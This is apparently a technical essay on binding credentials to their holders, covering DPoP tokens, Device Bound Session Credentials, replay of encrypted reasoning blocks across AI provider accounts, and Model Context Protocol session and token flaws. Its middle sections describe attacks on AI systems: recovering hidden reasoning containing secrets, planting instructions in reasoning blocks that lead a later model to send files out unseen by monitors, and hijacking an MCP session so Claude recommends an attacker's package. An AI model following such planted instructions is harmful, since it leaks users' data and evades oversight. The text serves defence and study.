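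An attacker who can run code on the machine, as METR's could through SSH, can have the client sign any request without stealing the key. If the key can't leave the machine, the attacker needs the client to be online, except when using proofs made in advance. Fett and colleagues describe how hostile code in a browser application can avoid this limit. It can start a new authorization that needs no click from the user, supply the attacker's own public key, and obtain tokens that work on the attacker's computer after the client has gone offline.

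A sidecar has the same problem as a secret broker, since it serves whoever controls the agent. It can at least refuse to contact services not on an approved list and log each request it signs.

### Retries, long jobs and services that accept only bearer tokens

Programs routinely resend a request when a network connection fails. The second attempt can be identical to the first with a bearer token, but a server that records the identifiers of DPoP proofs will reject the copy, so Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every attempt. Nonces can also add a delay, because the server may refuse a request, send a nonce and wait for the client to try again. The server can usually avoid this by sending the next nonce with a successful response.

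Jobs that run overnight are harder because the agent's access token will probably expire before the job ends, and the agent then has to use its refresh token. If the client has no login of its own at the authorization server, DPoP requires it to refresh with the same key it used at the start. In that case, if the agent restarts on a new machine and the old one held the only copy of the key, the refresh token no longer works and the job stops until Alice approves it again. Backing up the key avoids the interruption but creates another copy that a thief could steal.

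Certificates have a similar problem. A token that contains the old certificate's hash does not match the new one, so an agent that replaces its certificate every hour also needs new tokens every hour.

The draft also has a problem with long connections. It allows a server that is short of memory to discard its record of the proofs it has checked and check them again when they next arrive. A proof signed an hour earlier would then fail the five-minute limit, so the client has to be ready to sign a new one even though the connection never closed.

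Fett and colleagues expect a service that supports only bearer tokens to accept a DPoP token as an ordinary one, since JWT verifiers ignore claims they do not recognize. This lets a company upgrade its services one at a time, but a thief who finds a token in a log can use it at any service that accepts that token and has not been upgraded. A service that supports both kinds must reject a DPoP token that arrives as a plain bearer token, or a thief could avoid the proof by leaving it out.

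As a compromise for clients without their own login, the authorization server can tie only the refresh token to the key and issue ordinary access tokens, which every existing service will accept. A stolen access token works until it expires, but a stolen refresh token, the kind that attackers took from Drift, is useless without the key. The client can tell which kind of access token it received from a field in the response. If it needs an access token tied to the key and the field's value is "Bearer", it should discard the response.

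### Proxies, and what happened to Token Binding

On large websites, a proxy usually ends the client's TLS connection, reads the request and forwards it to the server over a second connection. DPoP still works because the proof is sent inside the request, although if the proxy changes the request's URL, the server needs the original to check the proof. With certificates, the server has no direct TLS connection to the client, so it has to trust the proxy to report which certificate the client used.

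The draft excludes these arrangements unless the proxy runs alongside the service and checks the proof itself. A remote proxy could pass E along in a header, but the server would then have to rely on the proxy's report of the connection, which Krishnan and colleagues consider a much weaker guarantee.

Ladd (2026) raised this on the OAuth working group's mailing list on 20 May, the day the draft was announced there. He recalled several earlier attempts to tie credentials to TLS connections, all of which failed because "TLS and HTTP don't line up". Requests from one client constantly move between connections, and operators often can't modify their proxies to pass on the necessary value. He thought a general solution was possible, with the first machine to terminate the TLS connection supplying a value that the machines behind it can use, but he expected it to take a lot of work.

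Krishnan (2026) answered that TLS in practice always runs between intermediaries, and that sidecars fit this pattern. This is a fair reply for a company that controls both ends of the connection, as many do with their internal services, but it doesn't help an agent that calls an outside company's service through that company's load balancer.

Three days later, Richer (2026) asked on the same list whether the draft avoided the problems of *Token Binding*, which the IETF had published in October 2018 as RFC 8471 and two companion standards. Token Binding also tied tokens to TLS, using a long-lived key that the client managed. Industry never widely adopted it, and Fett and colleagues, too, mention the lack of support for it as a reason for DPoP.

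Krishnan (2026) named three barriers to Token Binding in his reply. It needed a new TLS extension, so browser makers and TLS software developers had to add support before anyone could use it. Clients also reused its long-lived keys across connections, which created a persistent identifier. And nobody had specified how it should work when services exchange tokens along a chain. The draft adds that proxies required another specification.

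This account comes from someone promoting a successor. Its most persuasive part seems to be the dependence on browser makers, since a website gains nothing from a feature its visitors' browsers lack. Missing support for token exchange explains less, because the IETF didn't publish that standard until January 2020. Web pages cannot read E, so the draft leaves browsers out and avoids depending on their makers.

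Denis raised another objection to Token Binding on the OAuth list. Two cooperating clients can defeat it, because one can compute what the other needs without revealing its key. The same is true of DPoP, as the bank employee's proofs show.

### Device Bound Session Credentials for browser cookies

Browsers now have a separate defense against cookie theft, the method that malware used against Claude users. Google announced *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC) in April 2024. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that Chrome creates a key pair on the user's device and protects it with the Trusted Platform Module, a security component built into the computer. The website can then request proof that the user is still on the same device.

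VPNCentral's *Google starts rolling out device-bound Chrome sessions* describes how the website issues a short-lived cookie and Chrome must prove that it holds the key to get the next one. The browser does not sign every request, so a stolen cookie still works for anyone until it expires. However, the thief can't renew it from another computer and would need malware that stays on the device to copy each new one.

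Chrome for Windows has had DBSC since early 2026. Rubery dates it to Chrome 145, but on 9 April *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced public availability in Chrome 146 and said that macOS would follow in an upcoming release. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), now generally available* (2026) reported that DBSC was on by default for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software. Other websites have to add support themselves, so someone who logs in to an AI service with an up-to-date copy of Chrome is protected only if that service has done so.

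## Encrypted reasoning blocks that were accepted in any account

In mid-2026, the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted reasoning blocks outside the conversations that had produced them, including blocks from other users' accounts. Reasoning blocks should be easier to bind than tokens, because the company that issues a block is also the only one that checks it, whereas key-bound tokens only work if a client, an authorization server and a resource server follow the same rules.

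### Why an API gives the client reasoning it cannot read

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Providers now hide these steps and usually show customers a summary at most. This is partly to prevent *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. The steps can also contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

The model still needs the steps on later turns. If the shop's assistant has already worked out that Alice's kettle is under warranty, it shouldn't have to work that out again when she sends her next message. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends passing earlier reasoning back because this improves the answers and lowers the cost.

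Many API conversations are *stateless*, meaning the provider stores nothing between requests and the client sends the whole conversation each time. This saves the provider storage, and some customers don't want the provider to retain their data. So instead of keeping the reasoning on its own servers, the provider has the client store it in an encrypted block and send it back with the conversation.

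No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes a typical block as a header, a nonce, a ciphertext and an authentication tag. The header may name the model and the key. The encryption prevented the client from reading the reasoning or altering it undetected, but the provider did not reliably check which account or conversation a block came from. It took a valid block as evidence that one of its models had produced the reasoning, and the model receiving the block could then treat it as its own earlier thinking.

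### Green's replay tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green noticed the blocks in May 2026, when he was setting up an agent and got an error message about a signature. He spent a weekend testing them and described the results in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The API returned an error whenever he changed any of the encrypted data, but it accepted old blocks that he sent back unmodified. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted blocks in the wrong order, in new sessions and in different accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across models, while the Claude models were stricter.

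An accepted block might still have had no effect, since the server could decrypt it without the model using it. Most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, though, he took a block from a session in which the model had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it into a new session on a different account, where GPT-5.5 produced the same number unprompted. He had less success with secrets he had told the model to withhold in the original session, because it mostly followed that instruction after the replay too.

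The replays show that the provider's choice of key did not depend on the account presenting the block. Green inferred that each provider probably used a single global key for everyone's reasoning. The replays don't quite prove this, because a provider could hold several keys and pick one using the block's header.

A shared key also encrypts more blocks, each of which needs a different nonce. Green found 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks and thought they were probably a bit too short. If the provider chooses nonces at random, the chance of at least one repeat among n blocks under the same key is roughly n² / 2⁹⁷. That is about 6 in a million for a trillion blocks, but about 6 per cent for 100 trillion. Separate keys for each account would keep n much smaller.

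Some evidence weighs against the cross-account result for OpenAI. LiteLLM makes software that spreads a company's requests over several model accounts. In February 2026, three months before Green's tests, its customers began to see OpenAI's API reject reasoning blocks with a message that the "organization_id did not match the target organization". In *Incident Report*, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) concluded that OpenAI encrypted each organisation's blocks with a separate key. The message is at least as consistent with OpenAI comparing organisation identifiers, since decryption with the wrong key normally fails without giving a reason.

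Green's two accounts may have belonged to one organisation, or OpenAI may have checked only some requests. The second explanation seems more likely because Panfilov and colleagues later managed to use blocks from strangers' GPT sessions.

Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, apart from its reliance on developers. He still wanted both companies to stop replays across sessions and accounts, though he admitted he could not say exactly what harm the replays might cause.

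### What the public transcripts contained

By August there was a clearer answer. Panfilov and colleagues had tested the three companies' APIs in early July and distinguished three kinds of compatibility. *Session* compatibility lets a user send blocks back in a different order or in a later conversation. With *user* compatibility, a block also works for someone else, and with *model* compatibility it works with a different model from the same provider. They tested the last of these by checking whether the receiving model reacted to the block's contents:

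| Provider | Model that produced the block | Models that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 only |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | All six Claude models tested |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra or Luna | All three GPT-5.6 models |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The same model and all three GPT-5.6 models |
| Google | Any of six Gemini models | All six |

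The Fable 5 row shows that Anthropic was already able to restrict a block to one model.

Panfilov and colleagues found that these kinds of compatibility together made it possible to recover the hidden text. Recovery was cheap, at an estimated $720 per 10,000 blocks. They recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on the code and data sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face.

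A language model then searched the text for private information. It flagged 0.3 per cent of the blocks, but sessions averaged 47 blocks each, and 328 sessions (4.9 per cent) leaked at least one real sensitive item. The researchers counted 182 credentials. Some came from benchmark runs, in which agents work on artificial tasks, often with invented personal details. Real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

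The genuine sessions yielded 704 private items of all kinds. Of these, 640 (about nine in ten) also appeared in the visible chat. The other 64 did not, which is more troubling because someone who checked the transcript before publishing it could not have found them. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained in the blocks after the user deleted them from the visible text.

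Asking an agent to clean up a session can make this worse, because the agent rereads the conversation and lists in its hidden reasoning the values it has to remove. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys that its user wanted removed from a repository. The user cannot edit the reasoning block afterwards, only delete it.

Replay also works in the other direction. Someone can plant instructions in a block and share the session, and a person who continues it gives those instructions to the model as its own past reasoning. In the researchers' tests, the later model followed them and sent files to an outside server. Neither the user nor a program that monitors the visible conversation would have seen the instructions. (A later section covers defences against planted instructions in general.)

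The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the providers has the original reasoning to compare with the recovered text. Panfilov and colleagues compared lengths instead, using 120 programming problems for each model. The web version of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports a median ratio of 1.00 between recovered and original length for all three providers, with 82 to 89 per cent of the texts within 5 per cent of the original, but texts of the same length can have different words. The 640 items that also appear in the visible chats are better evidence, since the recovery process is unlikely to have invented a matching password, but the 64 hidden items lack that support.

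The sample also included only sessions that people had chosen to publish. The researchers expect private session logs to contain more secrets, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

### Tying a block to its account, history and model

Panfilov and colleagues' main repair is to put a block's context into its associated data, as in the earlier example of the shop's encrypted note. Suppose the shop uses a provider's large model through an API account called "shop-1". Alice has sent two messages, and the model has produced a reasoning block for each. A simplified version of the repair looks like this:

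```
Turn 1
  h1 = H(enc(instructions, tools, "My kettle is broken"))
  A1 = enc("shop-1", "large", h1)
  R1 = Encrypt(K, N1, reasoning 1, A1)

Turn 2
  h2 = H(enc(instructions, tools, "My kettle is broken",
             answer 1, "It arrived on Monday"))
  A2 = enc("shop-1", "large", h2, H(R1))
  R2 = Encrypt(K, N2, reasoning 2, A2)
```

H is a hash function, and the instructions are the shop's text telling the model how to behave. When Alice sends a third message, the shop's software sends R1 and R2 back to the provider with the visible conversation. Before decrypting anything, the provider rebuilds A1 and A2, taking the account from the API key, the model from the request, and the history from the messages it just received.

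Unlike the refund service, a stateless API keeps no session records to check against. The history hash solves this problem because the provider computes it from the messages the model is about to read, so a thief who changes those messages also changes the hash.

In the table below, Bob has his own account with the provider, and Carol is another customer of the shop. The model is the original one unless the table lists a smaller one.

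| Replay | Account check | History check | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob puts R2 into a conversation of his own | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Bob copies the whole conversation into his account | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Carol gets R2 into her own chat with the shop | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Someone at the shop rewrites the instructions before R2 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
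| Someone at the shop sends the whole conversation to a smaller model | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Someone at the shop repeats the whole conversation and adds a question | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The account check takes the least work, with one comparison and no storage, and would have prevented strangers from reading published blocks. But the provider's customer is the shop, so the check doesn't separate Alice from Carol, whose chats both run through "shop-1". Green warned about this case, saying that an application that offers a chat to strangers must make sure they can't insert their own blocks. An attacker with a stolen API key, like METR's, would also pass the account check.

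The account check also does nothing to prevent distillation, because a distiller can produce the blocks in their own account. A provider that wants to protect its reasoning from its own customers therefore needs the history and model checks too.

Panfilov and colleagues also propose a lighter design that does not hash the full history. Each block records a hash of the reasoning just before it:

```
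c(n+1) = H(user || session || H(r(n) || salt2) || salt1)
```

Here r(n) is the reasoning in block n, the salts are extra values mixed into the hashes, and c(n+1) goes into the associated data of the next block. (The original formula uses one symbol for both the reasoning and the hash.) To check block 5, the provider decrypts block 4 and hashes its contents, and it checks block 4 against block 3 the same way. A thief therefore needs the whole chain, not just one block. As written, though, the formula covers only the reasoning, so it would not detect a change to the shop's instructions. The paper concedes that someone who replays an entire conversation in order can still pass.

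### Shortening, branching and switching models

These checks also break some ordinary uses. Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read at once, so client software often replaces the oldest messages with a summary. In the example, replacing Alice's first message would change h2, and the provider would reject R2. The provider cannot tell whether the shop was saving space or trying to put R2 in a misleading context.

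Panfilov and colleagues suggest a *Merkle tree* to allow for shortening. The provider hashes the blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, is left. If b1 to b4 are the hashes of four blocks, then

```
root = H( H(b1 || b2) || H(b3 || b4) )
```

The client can drop blocks 1 and 2 and send H(b1 || b2) in their place. The provider can still compute the root and confirm that blocks 3 and 4 are in the correct positions. It has to store the root, so the API is no longer completely stateless, but one hash takes far less space than a conversation.

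This protects the order of the surviving blocks but not the summary that replaces the old messages. If the client writes that summary, it can contain anything, including new instructions. It is safer for the provider to write it. Anthropic offers this, and its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, explains that the history check then starts from the provider's summary. A client can also write its own summary if it sends no old reasoning blocks with it.

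Branching is easier to support. If the shop wants to return to the first answer and try a different second message, it sends R1 with the same history and leaves out R2, so the history check passes. Panfilov and colleagues include branching among the uses that a naive binding to the full transcript would break, but this seems too pessimistic if the hash covers only what came before each block. A session identifier would break branching if each branch got a new identifier.

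They also list a rule that the provider should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break almost every stateless conversation, since the client returns R1 with the second message and again with the third. The provider would also have to keep a record of every block it had accepted. A one-use rule is much better suited to refund approvals than to conversation history.

Companies often move a conversation to a cheaper model, which can't continue the earlier reasoning if the provider ties each block to the model that made it. Panfilov and colleagues propose both strict separation between models and support for moving to a cheaper one, but these conflict. A provider has to choose between them, or at least decide which models protect reasoning well enough to share it.

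Anthropic's guide shows that a strict history check affects many small edits. Putting the current time into the model's instructions on every request, as some developers do, invalidates every earlier block, and so does changing the list of tools. Deleting a temporary reminder from the previous turn invalidates the blocks after it. For linked images, Anthropic checks the file rather than its address, so a new link to the same picture is harmless, but a link to "the latest screenshot" will fail once the picture changes. Anthropic has added features for most of these cases, such as a way to append new instructions without rewriting the old ones.

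A developer can set Anthropic's API either to return an error when blocks fail the history check or to drop those blocks. Dropping them is safe here because the model never receives the replayed reasoning, though it may have to redo some of the work.

Account checks cause problems too. LiteLLM's customers spread their load across several OpenAI accounts, and requests failed when a conversation moved from one account to another. Kankute and colleagues fixed this by labelling each block with the account that produced it and sending later requests to that account. A user of OpenAI's coding agent reported in a forum post, *Codex App*, that after hitting a usage limit they switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key and could not continue the same session. Copying the text into a new session worked but lost some of the context.

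### Keeping the reasoning on the server

The provider can avoid giving out encrypted reasoning by storing the reasoning on its own servers and giving the client a random identifier, which the client returns on the next turn. OpenAI offers this through the "previous_response_id" field. A published transcript then contains no ciphertext for anyone to decrypt, now or later.

Panfilov and colleagues consider that storing the reasoning with the provider and returning an identifier rules out replay entirely, but this is true only if the provider also checks which account sent the identifier. If the provider accepted it from any account, the identifier would be a bearer credential, and anyone who copied it from a transcript could use it. The check is easy because the provider can store the account next to the reasoning. The provider can also delete the reasoning when the customer asks.

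Storage costs money, complicates the API, and doesn't work for customers who don't allow the provider to keep their data. It also makes conversations harder to move. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that the API did not return an encrypted copy of stored reasoning. Without one, the developer could no longer switch projects partway through a conversation or resume one after 30 days.

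Another option, which several providers support, is to discard the reasoning after every turn. This leaves nothing to steal or replay, but the model loses its earlier reasoning.

If blocks do stay with the client, the provider needs a way to revoke them. It could keep a list of revoked blocks and add any that suddenly appear in many sessions. A list is impractical for blocks that predate the new checks, because the provider does not know which ones people have copied. Those blocks also don't identify the account or conversation they came from, so the provider cannot check whether they are being used elsewhere. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to retire the old keys and reject everything encrypted with them.

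This would also prevent customers from resuming long jobs they had paused. The researchers suggest accepting both formats for a limited time and letting customers exchange old blocks for new ones after proving that the session was theirs. Customers may find this hard to prove, since the old block does not identify its owner and a provider that keeps no data has no record of the session. Attackers could also still replay old blocks until the period ended.

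### The model still has to read the block

Binding limits who can present a block and in what setting, but the model still has to read the reasoning to continue from it. Once a request passes every check, the provider decrypts the block and gives the text to the model, which may then repeat some of it. In the last row of the replay table, for example, the shop is allowed to continue its conversation, but its next question might be an attempt to get at the reasoning.

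Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best and want providers to train models to refuse such requests. The Okta test showed that these refusals can fail. The researchers also advise users never to rely on a reasoning block to keep a secret safe.

Some information leaks even if the model repeats nothing. A longer block means the model did more reasoning, and Green showed that the amount of reasoning can depend on a secret in the model's instructions. In his tests, the response time revealed much the same information. Changing the associated data doesn't affect the block's length or the response time.

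### What the providers check now

All three providers acknowledged Panfilov and colleagues' report, and by August 2026 the original attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this largely to stricter validation of the blocks, for example by hashing session information into them, but do not say which provider made which changes.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its history check covers the instructions, the tools and every message before a block. Each block also records the previous one, so a client can remove blocks from the start of a conversation but not from the middle. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* lists the models that have this check and those that accept a block only from the account that created it, or from a linked account such as another in the same organisation. The position on 1 December 2026 was:

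| Model | History check, accounts created from 31 August 2026 | History check, older accounts | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. Owners of older accounts can enable the history check themselves. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API drops it without an error and the conversation continues.

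These bindings can't fully explain why the attacks stopped. Panfilov and colleagues did their experiments before 31 August, so their accounts were exempt from the history check by default, and the models they tested are not on the list. Anthropic also mentions improved detection of distillation and limits on moving reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones. For Claude models older than those in the table, Anthropic may have only blocked the extraction, or it may have added checks it has not described.

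OpenAI has restricted which models can use another model's reasoning. In July, the GPT-5.6 models could use reasoning from every earlier generation tested. By November, OpenAI was telling developers that reasoning carries over only within a model family. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can still use each other's reasoning, so the security of a block from the most capable of the three depends on how well the other two protect it.

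The error messages from February and May show that OpenAI was checking the organisation on at least some requests. It is less clear whether OpenAI now ties blocks to a conversation. Its *Changelog* lists no such change between late May and 5 November, though a company does not have to announce a security fix. The main evidence for Google is the failed attacks, which could mean either that Google now binds its blocks or that it has only stopped this way of reading them.

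Even with the new checks, someone may find another way to read the blocks already in public repositories, as long as the provider keeps the old key that encrypted them in service. Anthropic's two documents do not mention retiring old keys, and neither does OpenAI's changelog for those months. Retiring a key also cannot help if somebody has already recovered the text. Green's post had been public since late May, and Panfilov and colleagues say that many other researchers have since reported similar techniques.

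They advise anyone who has shared a transcript with its reasoning blocks to treat everything the model reasoned about as disclosed. Deleting the transcript does not remove other people's copies, so the owner should replace any password or key that the agent handled. This includes keys that the agent removed from the visible text, since it may have listed them in its reasoning.

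## Session identifiers and token audiences in the Model Context Protocol

A call to an outside tool can involve several companies, unlike a reasoning block. One company may have written the agent, another may run the tool, and a third may handle the logins. Many agents and tools communicate through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol project, 2026).

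An *MCP server* offers tools, such as "search the calendar" or "open a file". An *MCP client* is the part of the agent runtime that fetches the list of tools, sends a tool call when the model generates one, and returns the result. Some servers run on the user's computer and serve only that user, while others run remotely and have to distinguish between callers.

Until July 2026, a remote MCP server could use a *session identifier* to work out which exchange a message belonged to and where to send the answer, and an access token to decide whether the caller was allowed to read Alice's calendar. A browser's session cookie does both jobs, which is why a copied cookie was enough to get into a Claude account. MCP separates the two jobs, but a server can still make the mistake of trusting anyone who knows a session identifier.

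### A memory address as a session identifier

Oat++ is a C++ web framework, and oatpp-mcp is the add-on that lets applications built with it act as MCP servers. In October 2025 the software security company JFrog disclosed a vulnerability in oatpp-mcp, catalogued as CVE-2025-6515.

The add-on used an early method of sending MCP messages over the web. The client opened a connection and kept it open, and the server replied with a web address containing a session identifier. The client sent its requests to that address, and the server returned the answers through the open connection.

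JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) traces the flaw to the add-on using each session's address in the server's memory as its identifier. Two sessions open at the same time can't have the same address, so the identifiers looked unique. But when a session closes, the program frees its memory and will often put a later session at the same address. The later session then has an identifier that an earlier client already knows.

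The earlier client could therefore send a request into someone else's session. The server treated the request as the victim's own and sent the answer to the victim. Unusually for a hijacking, the attacker doesn't receive the answer, and the harm comes from what the victim's model does with it. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude to find a software package for image processing. Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine answer. A developer who installed that package would run the attacker's code.

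JFrog's formal advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10 (medium). An attacker needs network access to the server, and the victim's client must accept a response it didn't request. Most clients accept only responses with a number they expect, but JFrog found that these numbers usually count up from a low value, which makes them easy to guess. The advisory listed no mitigation when it was published.

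JFrog recommends random session identifiers with at least 128 bits of entropy, meaning 2¹²⁸ equally likely values. Even if a server had a million sessions open, an attacker would need about 3 × 10³² guesses on average to find a valid identifier.

Random identifiers would have prevented this attack, but they don't help if an identifier leaks. Alexander (2026) pointed out in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that MCP's official Python library routed messages by session identifier alone, without checking that the logged-in user had opened the session. Any other user of the server who obtained the identifier could therefore take over the session.

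### Handles in place of sessions

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions, as Alexander's document had proposed. The project's list of posts showed no newer revision in late November, and its roadmap schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

MCP moved to stateless requests mainly because nobody had settled how long a session should last, not because of security. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one until the user closed the program, so a server that stored a shopping basket in the session could lose it at any time. Few servers relied on sessions. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that servers never had to assign session identifiers. In Alexander's random sample of 1,000 open-source servers, 90 per cent did not use the identifiers in their own code, and only 0.5 per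 cent tied login data to them.

A server that has to remember something between calls now returns a *state handle*, an ordinary string that the model repeats in later calls:

```
create_basket()                     returns "bsk_a1b2c3"
add_item("bsk_a1b2c3", "kettle")
checkout("bsk_a1b2c3")
```

Handles are easier to leak than session identifiers because they are part of the conversation. They end up in chat logs and in the prompts that one agent writes for another. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and requires servers that use authorization to verify every request. It also recommends random handles, and storing each user's data under both the user and the handle:

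```
record = store[ user(verified token) + ":" + handle ]
```

The server keeps Alice's basket under "alice:bsk_a1b2c3". If Bob sends the same handle with his own token, the server looks for "bob:bsk_a1b2c3" and finds nothing. This is the user check from the refund example. Again, the server must not take the user's name from the request.

With this check in place, a handle doesn't have to be secret. Alexander compares it to the address of a Google document, which can appear in anyone's browser history because Google checks who is asking. Making the handle random still helps if a programmer forgets the check in one tool. On a server without logins, that randomness is the only protection, because the handle is a bearer credential.

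The user check does not separate Alice's conversations from each other. Alexander considers this an advantage because she can return to her basket in a new chat or let several agents fill it. He also wants people to be able to share things like baskets with colleagues, which is impossible if the server rejects everyone except the original user. To allow sharing, the server would need a list of permitted users for each basket, as Google has for each document.

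Sessions will remain in use for a time because servers that depend on them can stay on an older revision, and clients that support both revisions will continue to send those servers session identifiers.

### Naming the server a token is for

In OAuth terms a protected MCP server is a resource server. Before the client asks for a token, it has to name the server it wants to use, by means of a *resource indicator*. This is an OAuth extension from 2020, RFC 8707, and MCP has required it since June 2025. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the client add a parameter like this one when it asks for Alice's approval and again when it collects the token:

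```
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcalendar.example
```

The odd characters are the standard encoding of "https://calendar.example". An authorization server that supports the extension ties the token to that address, typically through the "aud" claim:

```
"sub": "alice"
"aud": "https://calendar.example"
"exp": 1791381600
```

The calendar server must then reject any token that was not issued for it.

The client has to send the `resource` parameter even though some authorization servers do not support it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) allows an MCP server to confirm in some other way that it is the token's intended recipient, but if it can't, it has to reject the token. The rule therefore depends partly on the authorization server, which the MCP server's operator may not control.

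The address should also be as specific as possible. If a company runs its calendar tools at "tools.example/calendar" and its file tools at "tools.example/files", both might accept a token issued for just "tools.example".

A client may use several authorization servers. If an attacker runs one of them, the client might send it an approval code from an honest server. Under the July revision, a client must compare the issuer named in a response, if there is one, with the issuer it expected. The client also must not reuse its registration details at a different authorization server.

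### One user, two servers and one token

Suppose Alice's agent uses one MCP server for her calendar and another for her files, and both servers trust the same authorization server. The agent has a token that Alice approved for the calendar. Bob, who works for the company that runs the calendar server, finds the token in the server's logs.

Bob sends the token to the files server. The signature is valid, the token has not expired and the subject is Alice, so a server that checks nothing else will open her files. That server would be a confused deputy, using its access to the files for Bob, who has none. A server that also compares the token's audience with its own address will find "https://calendar.example" and refuse the request.

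Now the calendar server needs one of Alice's files to attach to a meeting. The quickest way is to forward her token to the files server. MCP calls this *token passthrough* and forbids it. Forwarding the token would work only if the files server dropped the check that stopped Bob and accepted tokens meant for the calendar.

Passthrough is risky even with a token meant for the files server. If the calendar server forwards whatever it receives, a thief can send a stolen token through it, and the files server may treat the token as already checked. The files server may also log the request under the wrong program, which makes a theft harder to investigate. The calendar server should instead get a separate token for the files server, for example by token exchange, which the next section explains.

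Separate tokens don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Suppose the files server is a go-between for an outside storage company, and has registered there once on behalf of all its users. After Alice approves it, the storage company leaves a cookie in her browser and stops asking for her approval. An attacker who registers a program with the files server can then send Alice a link that starts a new authorization. When she opens it, the storage company recognises the cookie and doesn't ask her again, so the attacker's program gets access to her files even though every token has the correct audience. *Security Best Practices* therefore requires the go-between to ask Alice about each new client program before sending her on to the storage company.

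### How many servers follow the rules

Most remote servers seem to have no token audience to check. The largest count, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found 7,973 live servers through search engines that index machines on the public internet. About 41 per cent exposed their tools without authentication, 29 per cent relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and 30 per cent used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found OAuth to be even rarer, with 380 of the 414 servers it audited lacking it.

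Authorization is optional in MCP, so an open server doesn't necessarily break the protocol's rules. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers. Most appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records.

Hosting companies may have more influence than server developers over whether a server requires a login. The hosting platform Smithery puts a login in front of every server by default. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers on Smithery were open, compared with 35 per cent elsewhere. The 35 per cent figure appears to rest on only seven open servers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

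The best evidence on the user check comes from *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6,137 servers and found that 46.4 per cent either had no authorization or stored an earlier approval and reused it for other callers. In the second case, once Alice approves the server, it acts with her permission for later callers, who don't need to steal a token or guess a handle.

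Zhou and colleagues also closely tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, an anonymous program could register with any return address, so an attacker could have approval codes sent to themselves. All 119 servers register new clients automatically, and servers that register clients by hand may have fewer flaws.

The nine flaws the study looked for did not include missing audience checks or token passthrough, so its results don't show how many servers follow the two rules that would have stopped Bob. The passthrough ban is relevant to many of these servers, since 68 per cent of the 119 called outside services on their users' behalf.

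### The right audience on a stolen token

Bob can still use the token from the logs at the calendar server, where the audience is correct. MCP clients send the token with every request in an "Authorization: Bearer" header, and the July revision's authorization rules do not require proof of a private key. The rules require clients and servers to store tokens securely and recommend short-lived access tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's computer, the authorization server must also replace refresh tokens regularly.

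A key-bound token would stop Bob. DPoP isn't tied to one connection, so it looks like a reasonable fit for MCP now that any request can go to any of a server's machines. But the machines would need a shared record of used proofs to reject an exact copy of one, and the July revision was designed to avoid shared storage.

A DPoP proof also covers less in MCP than elsewhere, because it leaves out the request body. On an ordinary web service, reading a file and deleting it usually differ in method or address, so they need different proofs. An MCP client sends both as a POST to the same address, for example "https://files.example/mcp", and names the tool in the body. Someone who copied a token and a fresh, unused proof could change "read file" to "delete file", and the signature would still be valid.

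## Tokens that name the user, the agent and the task

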